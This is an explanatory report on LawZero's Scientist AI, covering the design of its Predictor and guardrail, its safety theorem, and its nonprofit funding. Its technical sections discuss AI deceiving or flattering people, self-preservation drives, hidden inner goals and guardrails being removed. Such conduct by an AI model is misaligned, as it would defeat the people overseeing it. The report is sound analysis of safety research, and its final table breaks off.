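# LawZero and nonprofit control of a non-agentic scientist AI

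## LawZero and the AI it is trying to build

LawZero is a Montreal nonprofit that works on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of modern AI, launched it on 3 June 2025. Its main project is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would estimate how probable claims are and explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio calls such a system non-agentic, meaning that it has no preferred outcomes and, unlike an agent, does not choose actions to bring them about. It therefore has no incentive to influence events through its answers.

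Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, incubated the organisation and then became its operating partner (LawZero, 2025). The technical team had over 15 researchers at the launch (LawZero, 2025), and the whole staff numbered about 40 by July 2026. LawZero has no product yet. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the first demonstrations of working products will come in 2027.

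A nonprofit may charge for its work, hold savings and pay salaries, but it may not distribute profits to owners or to the people who control it. This restriction does not determine who governs the organisation or what they may do with its technology. LawZero says it chose the nonprofit form to insulate itself from market and government pressure.

### How Scientist AI would work

Companies train today's language models in two main stages. A model first learns to continue human-written text, then receives rewards for answers that people rate highly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that both stages can produce "implicit agency", meaning goal-seeking that no designer specified. Imitating people may give a model human drives such as self-preservation, and rewards for approval may teach it to flatter or deceive. Their design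 tries to remove both sources of this agency during training, whereas most current safety work tries to correct the results afterwards.

Software first labels every record in the training text as either a communication act ("someone said X", with the source, venue and date) or a fact. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements are labelled as facts; everything else is labelled as a communication act. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, uses the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. His claim is false, but it is true that he wrote it. Similarly, many web pages claiming that the Earth is flat would teach the model about the people who write such pages, without necessarily changing its estimate of the Earth's shape. So far the labelling step exists only as a list of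 requirements, and Bengio and colleagues offer no finished algorithm for it.

A neural network called the Predictor then learns to assign probabilities to statements. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, obtained by updating a prior distribution P₀ over possible explanations of the world (one that favours short explanations, for instance) on the dataset D. For a statement y in a context x, the target is P₀(y | x, D), and the network's estimate, Q(y | x), should come as close to it as computing power allows. In the paper, "honest" means approximating the posterior in this way. The Predictor can be wrong because the data are thin or the prior is poor, but its answers don't depend on any preference about their effects.

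Most text outside mathematics and science consists of claims, so the network needs a way to learn to estimate whether X is true, rather than whether people would say X. For this, a second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might explain a record. When the record is "author A wrote X", one of the proposals must be "X is true". The Predictor assigns that statement a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the statement helps explain A's remark and the related evidence. One underlying fact can explain many remarks by many people, so Bengio and colleagues expect facts to play the central role in the model's explanations, but they call this an assumption that experiments still have to test.

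Training also follows a rule called consequence invariance. No part of the process may reward, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of what follows from using its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing among saved versions by their error after release. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, such as how a published price forecast could move the market. During training, such questions are hypothetical (what would happen if the system output this number?), and no reward is passed back. Results observed later can enter only as ordinary records in the dataset for a later training run.

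Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rule with a counter that moves up or down one step at a time, where forecasting "up" makes "up" more likely. A system with a hidden aim could use its forecasts to move the counter to +5 and hold it there. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot, because it has to treat mirror-image futures alike, so its forecasts must push the counter towards −5 as strongly as towards +5. The researchers point out that the rule does not prevent steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

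Separate, auditable code handles searching, using tools and releasing answers. That code includes a guardrail. For each candidate answer it obtains two estimates from the Predictor, the probability of a specified harm H if the answer goes out and the probability if it does not, and it withholds the answer when

log-odds(H | release) − log-odds(H | withhold) ≥ α

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is a threshold that people set. Doubling a small risk adds about 0.69 to the log-odds whether the risk started at one in a thousand or one in a million, so for rare harms α limits the relative increase in risk.

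### What the July 2026 paper claims to prove

When it released the paper on 2 July 2026, LawZero (2026) summarised the result by saying that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system if certain conditions hold. In the underlying theorem, a Predictor is dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, its whole deployment would raise the log-odds of H above a limit set by the designers, compared with a system that never answers.

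To bound the chance of this, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures distance from the honest posterior. Two quantities matter. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's starting values are random. C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

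probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof takes a few lines, since the share in each band is at most C × R and an average over bands cannot exceed that. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once one assumes the condition on C. The safety case therefore depends on informal arguments that C and R are small.

R is expected to be small because the harms in question need many false "safe" judgments that all serve one plan, and few patterns of error would do that. For example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot might judge 100 safety-critical turns for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error in the dangerous direction, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. Bengio and colleagues present the figure as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.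 The major caveat is that a hidden goal would make the errors dependent, since a network with a single internal rule for underrating harm would make all of them together. They give a technical version of the same concern in their appendix, where they note that the estimate can collapse if harmful errors line up with directions in which the loss barely changes.

The argument about C is that training contains no signal favouring the dangerous Predictors, so any concentration on them would have to come from accidental correlations. Nobody can compute C or R directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band through an adversarial search would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

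Several further conditions apply. The honest posterior must be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment, since many individually acceptable answers could together cause harm. The data must not have been selected to produce a particular effect. The accuracy claims hold only as data and computing power grow without limit. The Predictor also does not start from an existing language model. LawZero, a small organisation, can test the idea cheaply by fine-tuning open models, but Bengio concedes that those models lose the mathematical guarantees.

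The paper excludes misuse. Its theorem does not cover cases where someone deliberately uses an honest Predictor to do harm, or engineers the prior or the data so that the honest answer itself leads to harm. Bengio and colleagues also exclude isolated honest mistakes, hostile queries written to trick the system, groups of interacting Predictors, and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

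### Objections to the design

Much of the technical criticism concerns whether a strong predictor can stay free of goals. In the discussion under *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong forum post, one side argues that the model that best predicts varied data will probably be a goal-seeker, because goal-seeking reasoning is more general than rules of thumb. The other side replies that developers fit a model to past observations and extrapolate, while the argument assumes they lock a finished agent in a box and tell it to forecast.

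Bengio and colleagues consider a form of this worry, that training could produce an inner optimiser, a goal-seeking process inside the network's weights. They argue that such a process would either show up in the Explainer's readable statements or require a sustained, coordinated pattern of errors, which is rare according to the theorem. They acknowledge that the network could contain beliefs that no sentence expresses, and that the broader problem of eliciting a model's knowledge remains open. Their argument only partly answers the objection, because the claim that coordinated errors are rare depends on the same unmeasured C and R.

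Another complaint is that the line between predictor and agent is a matter of labels. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Bengio and co-authors, set out the proposal at length. A commenter on its LessWrong page observed that a program that grades chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the move it grades highest. The 2026 paper largely concedes the point. It says that a system can be agentic as a whole even if the Predictor inside it is not, and it limits its claims to how the Predictor came about and how its errors are distributed. Turning the predictor into an agent may therefore take little engineering, and LawZero now intends to do it.

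### From guardrail to agent

LawZero plans to use the Predictor first as a guardrail on other companies' agents, a job that needs only prediction. Be Giant gives Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples of the systems that Scientist AI would monitor. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. LawZero also expects Scientist AI to help scientists by proposing hypotheses and estimating their probability, in fields from medicine to climate research.

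In an interview with Rob Wiblin on 16 April 2026, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Bengio described the step after the guardrail as an agentic Scientist AI. This agent would be software that asks the Predictor how probable it is that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, then chooses actions based on the answers. Bengio said that a modified form of training would give it the same kind of guarantees. The July paper contains no proof of this, and it warns that training the Predictor itself on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to exclude.

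LawZero no longer aims to build only non-agentic AI. Bengio's earlier essay *AI Scientists* proposed systems that would "completely avoid the issue of AI alignment" because they would only form theories and never act autonomously. At the launch, his *Introducing LawZero* still described a completely non-agentic system, but ended with the hope of using it to design safe agents. LawZero's standard description of its aim changed from building "non-agentic AI" in June 2025 to building "a safe-by-design AI" in July 2026, and the July release also named agentic extensions as a direction of current research. In the interview, Wiblin suggested a commercial reason for the change, that the world is demanding agents, and Bengio agreed.

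### Why it matters who holds the system

A Predictor without goals answers anyone who can query it. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could misuse Scientist AI and that access will need to be restricted and regulated. They suggest that a public version answer only factual questions and refuse questions about what skilled agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. Those limits are part of the surrounding software, so anyone who holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained network, can run the Predictor without them.

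The guardrail depends on its owner in the same way. People choose the harm H, the threshold α and the acceptable level of remaining risk, and an operator who defined H as damage to its own interests would get an equally accurate filter. If an agent were built from the Predictor, people would also choose its goal.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to entrench its power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, because he sees a technical way to prevent the accident. He added that someone could still remove the guardrail or instruct the system to fend for itself. The theorem does not cover these cases, so protection depends on who holds the model's weights and what rules bind them.

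## Why Bengio chose a nonprofit

Bengio's case for a nonprofit begins with competition. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, even though all would do better by cooperating. A company that slows down to make its system safer falls behind rivals that do not, so companies cut corners. Bengio said that countries face the same incentives.

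Competition also limits what companies are willing to try. Bengio said his conversations with people inside the leading companies suggest that they are so focused on short-term survival that they make only small changes to their current approach. They could afford to test another one, but this would divert people and code from competing. Commercial demand also favours agents, which Bengio described at Davos in 2025 as where companies "can make the fast buck" (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*).

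A nonprofit has no shareholders to press it for growth. LawZero went further at its launch, claiming to be "insulated from market and government pressures". Its website now mentions only market pressures and thanks its "government partners", including Canada and Germany, which have jointly committed up to $300 million.

Leaving the commercial race does not determine how people will use the technology. Bengio told Goldman that LawZero would have to decide whom to work with, how to share its results and how to keep even a safe method from becoming "a tool of domination". He expects its board to help keep those decisions consistent with democratic values and human rights. The ban on distributing profits does not help with this, since a board with no financial stake can still choose the wrong partner.

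### The 2023 proposal

Bengio made most of this argument before LawZero existed. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, he proposed a network of laboratories in several democracies that would build defenses against "rogue AIs", his term for powerful AIs that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a human intended the harm. Each laboratory would be an independent nonprofit with this single mission. Governments would provide most of the funding but would not control the laboratories, and the rules would forbid using the technology for military or economic dominance.

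A multilateral umbrella organisation would set governance and safety standards for the network, and might also pool computing resources and part of the funding. Bengio wanted to link it to a global institution such as the United Nations to keep power from concentrating in a few rich countries. The laboratories would share discoveries with each other but keep their defensive methods secret from outsiders, much as military researchers do.

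Bengio wanted several laboratories so that if one produced a rogue AI, or if one member country ceased to be a democracy, the others would still have systems of comparable strength. He also worried that if regulation left dangerous systems to a few licensed laboratories, whoever controlled those laboratories might gain too much power.

In the essay, Bengio argued that the laboratories should be neither companies nor government bodies. He conceded that a company could probably raise money faster, and from several competing sources. But investors expect rising revenues and a growing market share, which would lead a company to withhold discoveries from other laboratories and perhaps to sacrifice some safety. His example was an AI that cannot act autonomously, which is safer than an agent but has far fewer commercial uses. Nearly two years later, LawZero set out to build such a system.

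Government money is also risky, because a government might want military superiority, an economic advantage over other countries or a weapon against its domestic opponents. In the essay, Bengio proposed negotiating the funding among several democracies, which could jointly rule out such aims. Nonprofit status would protect a laboratory from investors, and multilateral control would protect it from governments. LawZero adopted the nonprofit form without the rest of the network, beginning as a single laboratory supported by private donors, with no umbrella organisation above it.

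### Why people trust organisations that cannot pay out profits

Economists have a more general explanation for why a founder would give up the right to profits. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that nonprofits are a response to "contract failure", when buyers cannot judge or bargain over what they are getting. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) gives the example of emergency patients, who cannot compare hospitals. They have more reason to trust a hospital that cannot distribute profits, because it gains less by exploiting them. AI safety fits this description well, since a buyer cannot inspect a model for hidden goals, and LawZero itself cannot compute the quantities C and R on which its safety theorem depends.

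Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned the idea into a model with an entirely selfish founder. The founder first chooses between a company and a nonprofit, then sells one unit of a good, and only after collecting the money decides on its quality, q. No court can verify that quality. Customers correctly foresee what the founder will do, and they pay

P = z − m(s − q)

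where s is the standard they would like, z is what they would pay for a good of that standard, and m is the amount they deduct for each unit of missing quality. Producing the good costs c(q), and each extra unit of quality costs more than the last. Falling short of the standard also costs the founder b per unit in guilt or lost reputation.

A company's founder takes the surplus, P − c(q), as cash. A nonprofit's founder can spend it only inside the organisation, on things like better offices or shorter hours, and values each dollar spent this way at d, which is less than 1. The company's founder therefore raises quality until the cost of one more unit equals b, while the nonprofit's founder raises it until d times that cost equals b. The nonprofit's quality is always higher, because money saved by lowering quality is worth less to a founder who cannot keep it.

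Even a selfish founder will choose the nonprofit form if

(b + m)(q₂ − q₁) − [c(q₂) − c(q₁)] > (1 − d)[z − m(s − q₂) − c(q₂)].

The left side is the higher price and clearer conscience the founder gains from a believable promise of higher quality, minus the extra production cost. The right side is what the founder loses by taking the surplus in perks.

Suppose c(q) = q²/2, b = 2, d = 0.5, m = 5, s = 4 and z = 20. The founder then has the following options.

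| | Company | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 | 4 |
| Price | 10 | 20 |
| Production cost | 2 | 8 |
| Surplus | 8 | 12 |
| Value of the surplus to the founder | 8 | 6 |
| Guilt or lost reputation | 4 | 0 |
| Founder's net benefit | 4 | 6 |

The left side of the condition is 8 and the right side is 6, so the founder picks the nonprofit. If customers cared less about hidden quality (m = 3), the left side would fall to 4 and the founder would pick the company.

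If the good becomes more valuable, so that z rises from 20 to 40 while m stays at 5, the left side is still 8, but the right side rises to 16 because there is much more money that the founder cannot take home. The founder now gets 24 from a company and only 16 from a nonprofit. With these numbers, the founder does better with a company once z exceeds 24. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. If AI becomes as lucrative as its developers expect, the cost of staying nonprofit will rise with the value of the product.

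The commitment also has to last. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that nonprofit status reassures nobody if the founder can collect the money, convert the organisation into a company and keep the profits. They considered American law a fairly credible barrier to this, though they noted some abuses.

### How well the model fits an AI laboratory

In the model, nonprofit status restrains a founder who wants money. But a laboratory's leaders may care more about influence, fame or being first, and a nonprofit can spend its whole surplus on those. This moves d closer to 1. If the founder in the example valued a dollar of computing power at 80 cents, the nonprofit's quality would fall from 4 to 2.5, barely above the company's 2. The founder would still choose the nonprofit form, with a net benefit of 4.5 compared with 4 for the company, but customers would get little extra safety.

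Bengio's own history supports this concern. In the interview with Wiblin, he asked why, before ChatGPT, he had paid little attention to the risk of losing control of AI, although he had known the arguments for more than a decade. He answered that he was working on making AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work, adding, "It's not money." A ban on distributing profits would not have removed that motive.

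In the model, customers pay more to avoid poor quality because they suffer from it. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI would fall on people who never bought it, so buyers may offer little extra for safety, and a founder with m = 3 in the example then prefers a company. Donors who care about the public can pay for that safety instead. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argued that contract failure helps to explain organisations that serve donors but confuses the analysis of those that serve customers. LawZero has backers and no product, so it belongs in the first group.

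Glaeser and Shleifer extend their model to donors who want better quality but cannot write it into a contract. A gift to a company adds to the owner's profit, but a gift to a nonprofit weakens the founder's temptation to skimp on quality. With the gift, the founder can afford most of the perks worth having, so each further dollar is worth less to them. In the example, a gift that lowered the value of an extra dollar from 80 cents to 50 would raise quality from 2.5 to 4. This works for perks because people tire of them, but it may fail for computing power, since a laboratory trying to match the frontier can always use more.

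The same extension predicts that gifts fall by a dollar for every dollar a nonprofit receives from another source, because donors expect to have less effect on an organisation that is already rich. Glaeser and Shleifer report that, in American studies, public money significantly displaces private giving, though less than dollar for dollar. They also report that City Year, an American youth-service charity, had difficulty finding private donors early on, apparently because it already had large public funds. A government grant could therefore leave a nonprofit more dependent on the state than the size of the grant alone suggests.

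The biggest mismatch between Glaeser and Shleifer's model and LawZero is when the money arrives. The founder in the model collects the price before producing anything and never needs an investor. An AI developer has to pay for processors, staff and training runs long before it has anything to sell, and a nonprofit cannot raise that money by selling shares. Glaeser and Shleifer explain why someone might choose a nonprofit when capital is no obstacle, which is a much easier case than LawZero's.

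Other scholars doubt that nonprofit status signals quality. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, argues that managers of nonprofits and for-profits alike will cheat on quality, because they want leisure as well as income and low quality saves both effort and money. Untrustworthy founders can also adopt nonprofit status, and if they are inefficient, it costs them even less than it costs honest founders. This is a strong objection to treating nonprofit status as proof of quality. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that the form removes the temptation to take home money saved on safety.

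Reputation can sometimes replace nonprofit status as an assurance of quality. Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extended the 2001 model to repeated dealings and found that founders prefer for-profit status where they can sustain a reputation. That could apply to a coding assistant, whose customers use it daily and can leave when it fails, but not to protection against a rare catastrophe, where a long record without accidents may be weak evidence of safety and the first failure could come too late for anyone to learn from it. Bengio's argument is therefore stronger for a safety guardrail than for ordinary AI products.

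### The case for commercial laboratories

The main counterargument is that an organisation has to be at the frontier to influence it. According to Goldman, Bengio has found that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they can do nothing positive with AI unless they stay at the frontier. An episode in April 2026 gives this argument some support. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, reports that Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, had identified thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The company released it only to a small group of firms so that they could secure vital systems before attackers had similar tools. A laboratory with a weaker model would not have had such a capability to withhold, and so could not have given early warning.

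A safe AI system also does little good if nobody adopts it. Linch, a commenter on the 80,000 Hours interview, argued that an army whose AI shoots would have an advantage over one whose AI only answers questions about where to aim, and expected businesses to face similar pressure. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought Scientist AI would be more promising if a global ban on superintelligence came first. Without a ban, he expected many people to ask the system how to build a superintelligence, whatever it said about the danger. On these views, a nonprofit outside the race can refuse to build dangerous agents, but its refusal may not reduce the number that others build.

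Capital is another consideration. The 80,000 Hours summary of the interview says that a true frontier-scale Scientist AI would cost billions of dollars, and safety research on models of that size needs access to them. Investors will supply that much money in exchange for a share of future profits. Gad Weiss, a guest on a Lawfare podcast about OpenAI's structure, argued that better terms for capital and talent could make OpenAI a stronger competitor, and that society could benefit from what it then built. A successful company can also fund safety work from its revenue, without having to persuade donors whenever a grant runs out.

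Commercial laboratories have owners and customers to check their managers. In *The Governance of Not-for-Profit Firms*, Glaeser observes that the only check on a nonprofit's managers is often a board that rarely answers to anyone outside. He found significant signs of capture by elite workers in hospitals, museums, universities and the church, and argued that the main restraint on such capture is the need to compete in outside markets. In an AI nonprofit, the elite workers would be senior researchers, and a laboratory funded by grants with no product to sell lacks most of that restraint. Its board also answers to no voters, although its decisions could affect people in every country.

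Hwang and Lund offer a partial defence of nonprofits. They argue that a shared purpose can replace shareholders' supervision by discouraging managers from serving themselves and by aligning employees' aims with the organisation's. They also think the nonprofit form makes organisations more stable, citing American hospitals, where about 0.9% of for-profits close each year, compared with roughly 0.2% of nonprofits. But patients and insurers pay hospitals, so the comparison is weak evidence about a laboratory without revenue. Hwang and Lund also count Anthropic among their examples, because its founders gave control of a for-profit company to a charitable trust. If such a trust works, a laboratory can protect its purpose and still sell shares, which weakens the case for a pure nonprofit.

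### Bengio's reply and the coalition he prefers

Bengio told Goldman that the companies' belief that they are necessary is a case of "motivated cognition", in which people suppress thoughts that threaten their view of themselves. He said he had done the same as a researcher. Many people at the companies may do this, but that does not show that they are wrong about the frontier. Wiblin made a similar complaint in the interview, noting that critics also accuse safety researchers of wanting to believe that their work matters. Bengio agreed that people have to answer each argument in turn.

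Bengio has a better answer, based on the prisoner's dilemma, to the claim that useful safety research can only happen at the frontier. A company there has influence only while it keeps its place, and Bengio says keeping it takes up the attention a safer method would need. The company can delay a release or restrict access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but it will hesitate to move a large part of its staff to an untested design. A laboratory outside the race can take that risk. LawZero plans to compare small models trained by its method with ordinary models of the same size, then seek the billions needed for full scale from companies, governments or philanthropists. It therefore depends on richer organisations to put the result into use.

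Bengio accepts much of the criticism about accountability and applies it to companies as well. He objected to the Mythos release because "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else", and asked about the companies and countries that did not get access. He called for a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee the development and deployment of advanced AI, and for international commitments that include China.

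Bengio would prefer that a coalition of countries, rather than any single company or government, control the most powerful systems. The members, initially democracies, would agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits widely and never use it to dominate other countries. He thinks a diverse coalition would be harder to capture because it could survive one bad member. He also thinks that middle powers such as Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, along with the European Union, could overtake the leading laboratories by specialising in safety. By his own account of the race, however, these countries face the same temptation to cut corners.

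No such coalition controls LawZero yet. For now, its directors, who are also private individuals, will decide who receives the technology and on what terms.

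## Money from donors and governments

Private donors paid for LawZero's first year. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it several times as much as it had announced from those donors. Because a nonprofit has no shares to sell, none of these backers owns part of LawZero, but they decide what to fund and whether to fund it again.

### Private donors

LawZero began in June 2025 with about US$30 million. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) lists four of the donors: Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Schmidt Sciences, the research charity of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy; the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks; and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari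 Tuna. The launch coverage does not break the total down by donor, so one donor may have supplied most of it.

Bengio told Axios that the US$30 million would fund LawZero's basic research for about 18 months (*AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*). That is US$20 million a year, and the money would have run out around December 2026. He did not expect trouble raising more because he was certain that more investors now understood the risks, and he mentioned governments as possible backers.

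In August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation to develop safety algorithms and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems). The grant brought the total raised to over US$35 million. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, reported that LawZero did not disclose the amount of the grant. The new total is about US$5 million higher than the earlier one, but the grant may have been a different size, because both totals are rounded and other gifts may have arrived in between.

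The next donor LawZero announced was NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) said that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing parts of Scientist AI. It did not say how much the gift was worth.

### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Some of these donors have also invested in the companies whose products Scientist AI is meant to check. Tallinn led Anthropic's US$124 million funding round, announced in May 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. LawZero's funding announcements do not mention these investments or how much each man still holds.

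A conflict of interest arises when someone deciding for an organisation would gain from deciding against its interests. A donor without a board seat does not make LawZero's decisions, so such a donor's investment in Anthropic does not by itself create a conflict of interest inside LawZero. Tallinn's money also reached LawZero through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that manages giving on behalf of donors.

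The donor's decision about whether to give again is a bigger concern. Suppose a donor gives LawZero US$5 million and owns US$1 billion of shares in an AI company. If LawZero published a finding that lowered the value of those shares by 1%, the donor would lose US$10 million, twice the gift. A donor who cared mainly about money would then have a reason to stop giving, and LawZero's managers could foresee this.

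LawZero's success could help or hurt such a shareholder, depending on what LawZero builds. A good guardrail would benefit Anthropic's owners by making an agent such as Claude easier to sell to cautious customers. An agentic Scientist AI could take customers from Claude, and strong evidence that companies should stop training their present models would cost the owners far more. The possible conflict has therefore grown as LawZero has moved from a guardrail towards an agent.

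The donors' other giving suggests that profit is not their main motive. Fortune (2026) describes Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute as existential-risk funders, which support work to prevent human extinction or a comparable disaster. The institute also organised the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models, a step unlikely to benefit anyone holding AI shares. However, donors who know and trust the people at one AI company may still judge its methods too kindly, even if they sell their shares.

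NVIDIA has a more straightforward interest, because it sells chips to most of the leading laboratories and gains from any approach to AI that needs a lot of computing, including Bengio's. It would lose if governments limited the size of training runs. Axios notes that Bengio has called for tougher regulation of AI development and the breakup of big technology companies. This public advocacy might give NVIDIA a reason to withdraw its support, though his technical research gives it little.

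The Gates Foundation has a weaker link to the industry. Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, but the foundation is a separate charity. Hemmadi reports that it wants to use AI to reduce poverty and improve health. LawZero accordingly emphasised scientific research and drug discovery when it announced the grant.

### The commitment from Canada and Germany

The public money grew out of an agreement on industrial policy. In December 2025, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, launched a Canada–Germany Digital Alliance. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025) describes the alliance as a way to speed up joint work on AI and digital sovereignty, and reports that the ministers stressed the need for "commercial champions" that could compete globally. They planned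 a joint declaration to encourage the commercialisation and adoption of AI.

Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2026. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) reports that the declaration identified LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. The new Sovereign Technology Alliance was meant to build AI capacity among trusted partners and reduce "strategic technology dependencies".

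Five days later, Solomon said in New Delhi that Canada had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that LawZero was starting a campaign to grow to more than 200 staff but could not yet say how much money it was seeking. An unnamed source put the federal amount under discussion above $100 million, according to *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, The Gentle Light's unsigned summary of a *Globe and Mail* report.

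LawZero had lobbied for the money. The lobbying tracker Lobbied Canada lists 12 communications with officials in a year on its page *LawZero*. LawZero asked about two federal programmes, the AI Compute Access Fund and the Strategic Response Fund. The second, worth C$5 billion, helps firms hit by tariffs to adapt and grow, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlighting measures to protect, build, and transform Canadian strategic industries* (2025). Neither programme exists to make AI safe, so an applicant has to show what it would do for Canadian industry. The lobbying entries do not show which fund, if either, will pay Canada's share.

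The two governments announced funding of up to C$300 million at the ALL IN conference in Montreal on 16 September 2026. LawZero (2026) plans to spend the money on a larger research team, a new office in Berlin and computing capacity in Canada.

These amounts are in Canadian dollars, whereas LawZero reported its earlier totals in US dollars. At about C$1.40 to the US dollar, C$300 million is about US$214 million, roughly six times the US$35 million LawZero had announced by August 2025. LawZero's German version, issued on 17 September, has US dollars in its headline and Canadian dollars in its text, so anyone who read only the headline would overestimate the commitment by about C$120 million.

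Germany and Canada are splitting the cost about equally. An AFP report, carried by Unternehmen-Heute as *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, puts Germany's share at €100 million. *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, gives Canada's share as C$150 million and converts Germany's €100 million to more than C$160 million. Together, the shares come to slightly over C$300 million, so at least one of the published figures is probably rounded.

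Neither LawZero's announcement nor the press coverage gives payment dates, conditions or rules about who may use the results. The one exception is a statement by the German digital ministry, which told AFP that its money would support research and development at LawZero's new German site. The "up to" figure is a maximum, so LawZero may receive less.

By Bengio's original estimate, the launch money would have run out less than three months after this announcement. Later gifts will have made it last longer, though hiring will have used it up faster. A nonprofit that is running down its savings while it negotiates will find it hard to refuse conditions.

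### How a grant gives a funder influence

A funder can restrict a grant to a stated purpose, but the restriction does not always change what the recipient does. Suppose a laboratory already plans to spend C$25 million on computing. If a government gives it C$20 million for computing only, the laboratory can move C$20 million of its own money to something else, and the restriction has no effect. If the government gives C$40 million, the laboratory has to buy C$15 million more computing than it planned or leave that part of the grant unspent.

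The Gates Foundation's grant was probably harmless, since LawZero needed benchmarks and algorithms anyway. The German money could have a much larger effect. If Germany paid its €100 million over five years, and each employee cost €200,000 a year including overheads, the grant would support 100 people in Berlin, more than twice LawZero's total staff in July 2026. Unless the German site can also spend the money on computing or on work elsewhere, the grant will put much of the laboratory's growth in Berlin.

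Governments can also attach conditions to their money. Canadian federal rules distinguish a "grant", which the recipient does not have to account for afterwards, from a "contribution", which depends on performance conditions in an agreement and can be audited. Under a contribution agreement, a government can pay in instalments and release each one only after the recipient reaches a milestone. LawZero's announcement uses the word "funding", which could mean a grant or a contribution.

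Milestones are a particular problem for LawZero because nobody can compute C and R, the quantities its safety argument depends on. An official approving a payment needs something visible, such as the number of researchers hired, a benchmark score or a working demonstration. The quickest way to produce a demonstration is to fine-tune an existing open model, but that gives up the mathematical guarantees. A payment schedule based on demonstrations could draw staff away from the slower work of training the Predictor from scratch, even if every official wanted a safe system.

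Other conditions can still apply after the money is spent. A government might demand a licence to use the laboratory's inventions, or require it to offer the technology to domestic companies first. It might also require the laboratory to get government consent before sending model weights abroad, or to repay the grant if it moved its headquarters. If LawZero proved that its training method was safer, Bengio would presumably want Chinese laboratories to use it too, and a consent clause could let one government prevent that.

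A funder can influence a nonprofit without threatening to end its support. Managers who expect to ask for more money next year may delay a report that would embarrass the minister who decides on funding, or choose a research topic the ministry likes. Outsiders cannot easily see these choices, and the managers may not notice that they are making them. Private donors could offer an alternative, but Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts that they will give less once a nonprofit has large public funds.

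### A budget with one main funder

A hypothetical laboratory spends C$75 million a year. A government provides C$60 million, the yearly amount if the Canadian and German commitment were paid evenly over five years, and donors provide the other C$15 million. The laboratory employs 200 people at an average cost of C$200,000, has a fixed contract for computing and keeps a reserve of C$15 million. The figures are invented except for the total of the commitment and the staff target of 200. Amounts in the table are in millions of Canadian dollars a year.

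| | Normal year | Government leaves, no cuts | Government leaves, half the staff go | Two equal governments, one leaves, half the staff go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | 60 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Donors | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Salaries | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Computing contract | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
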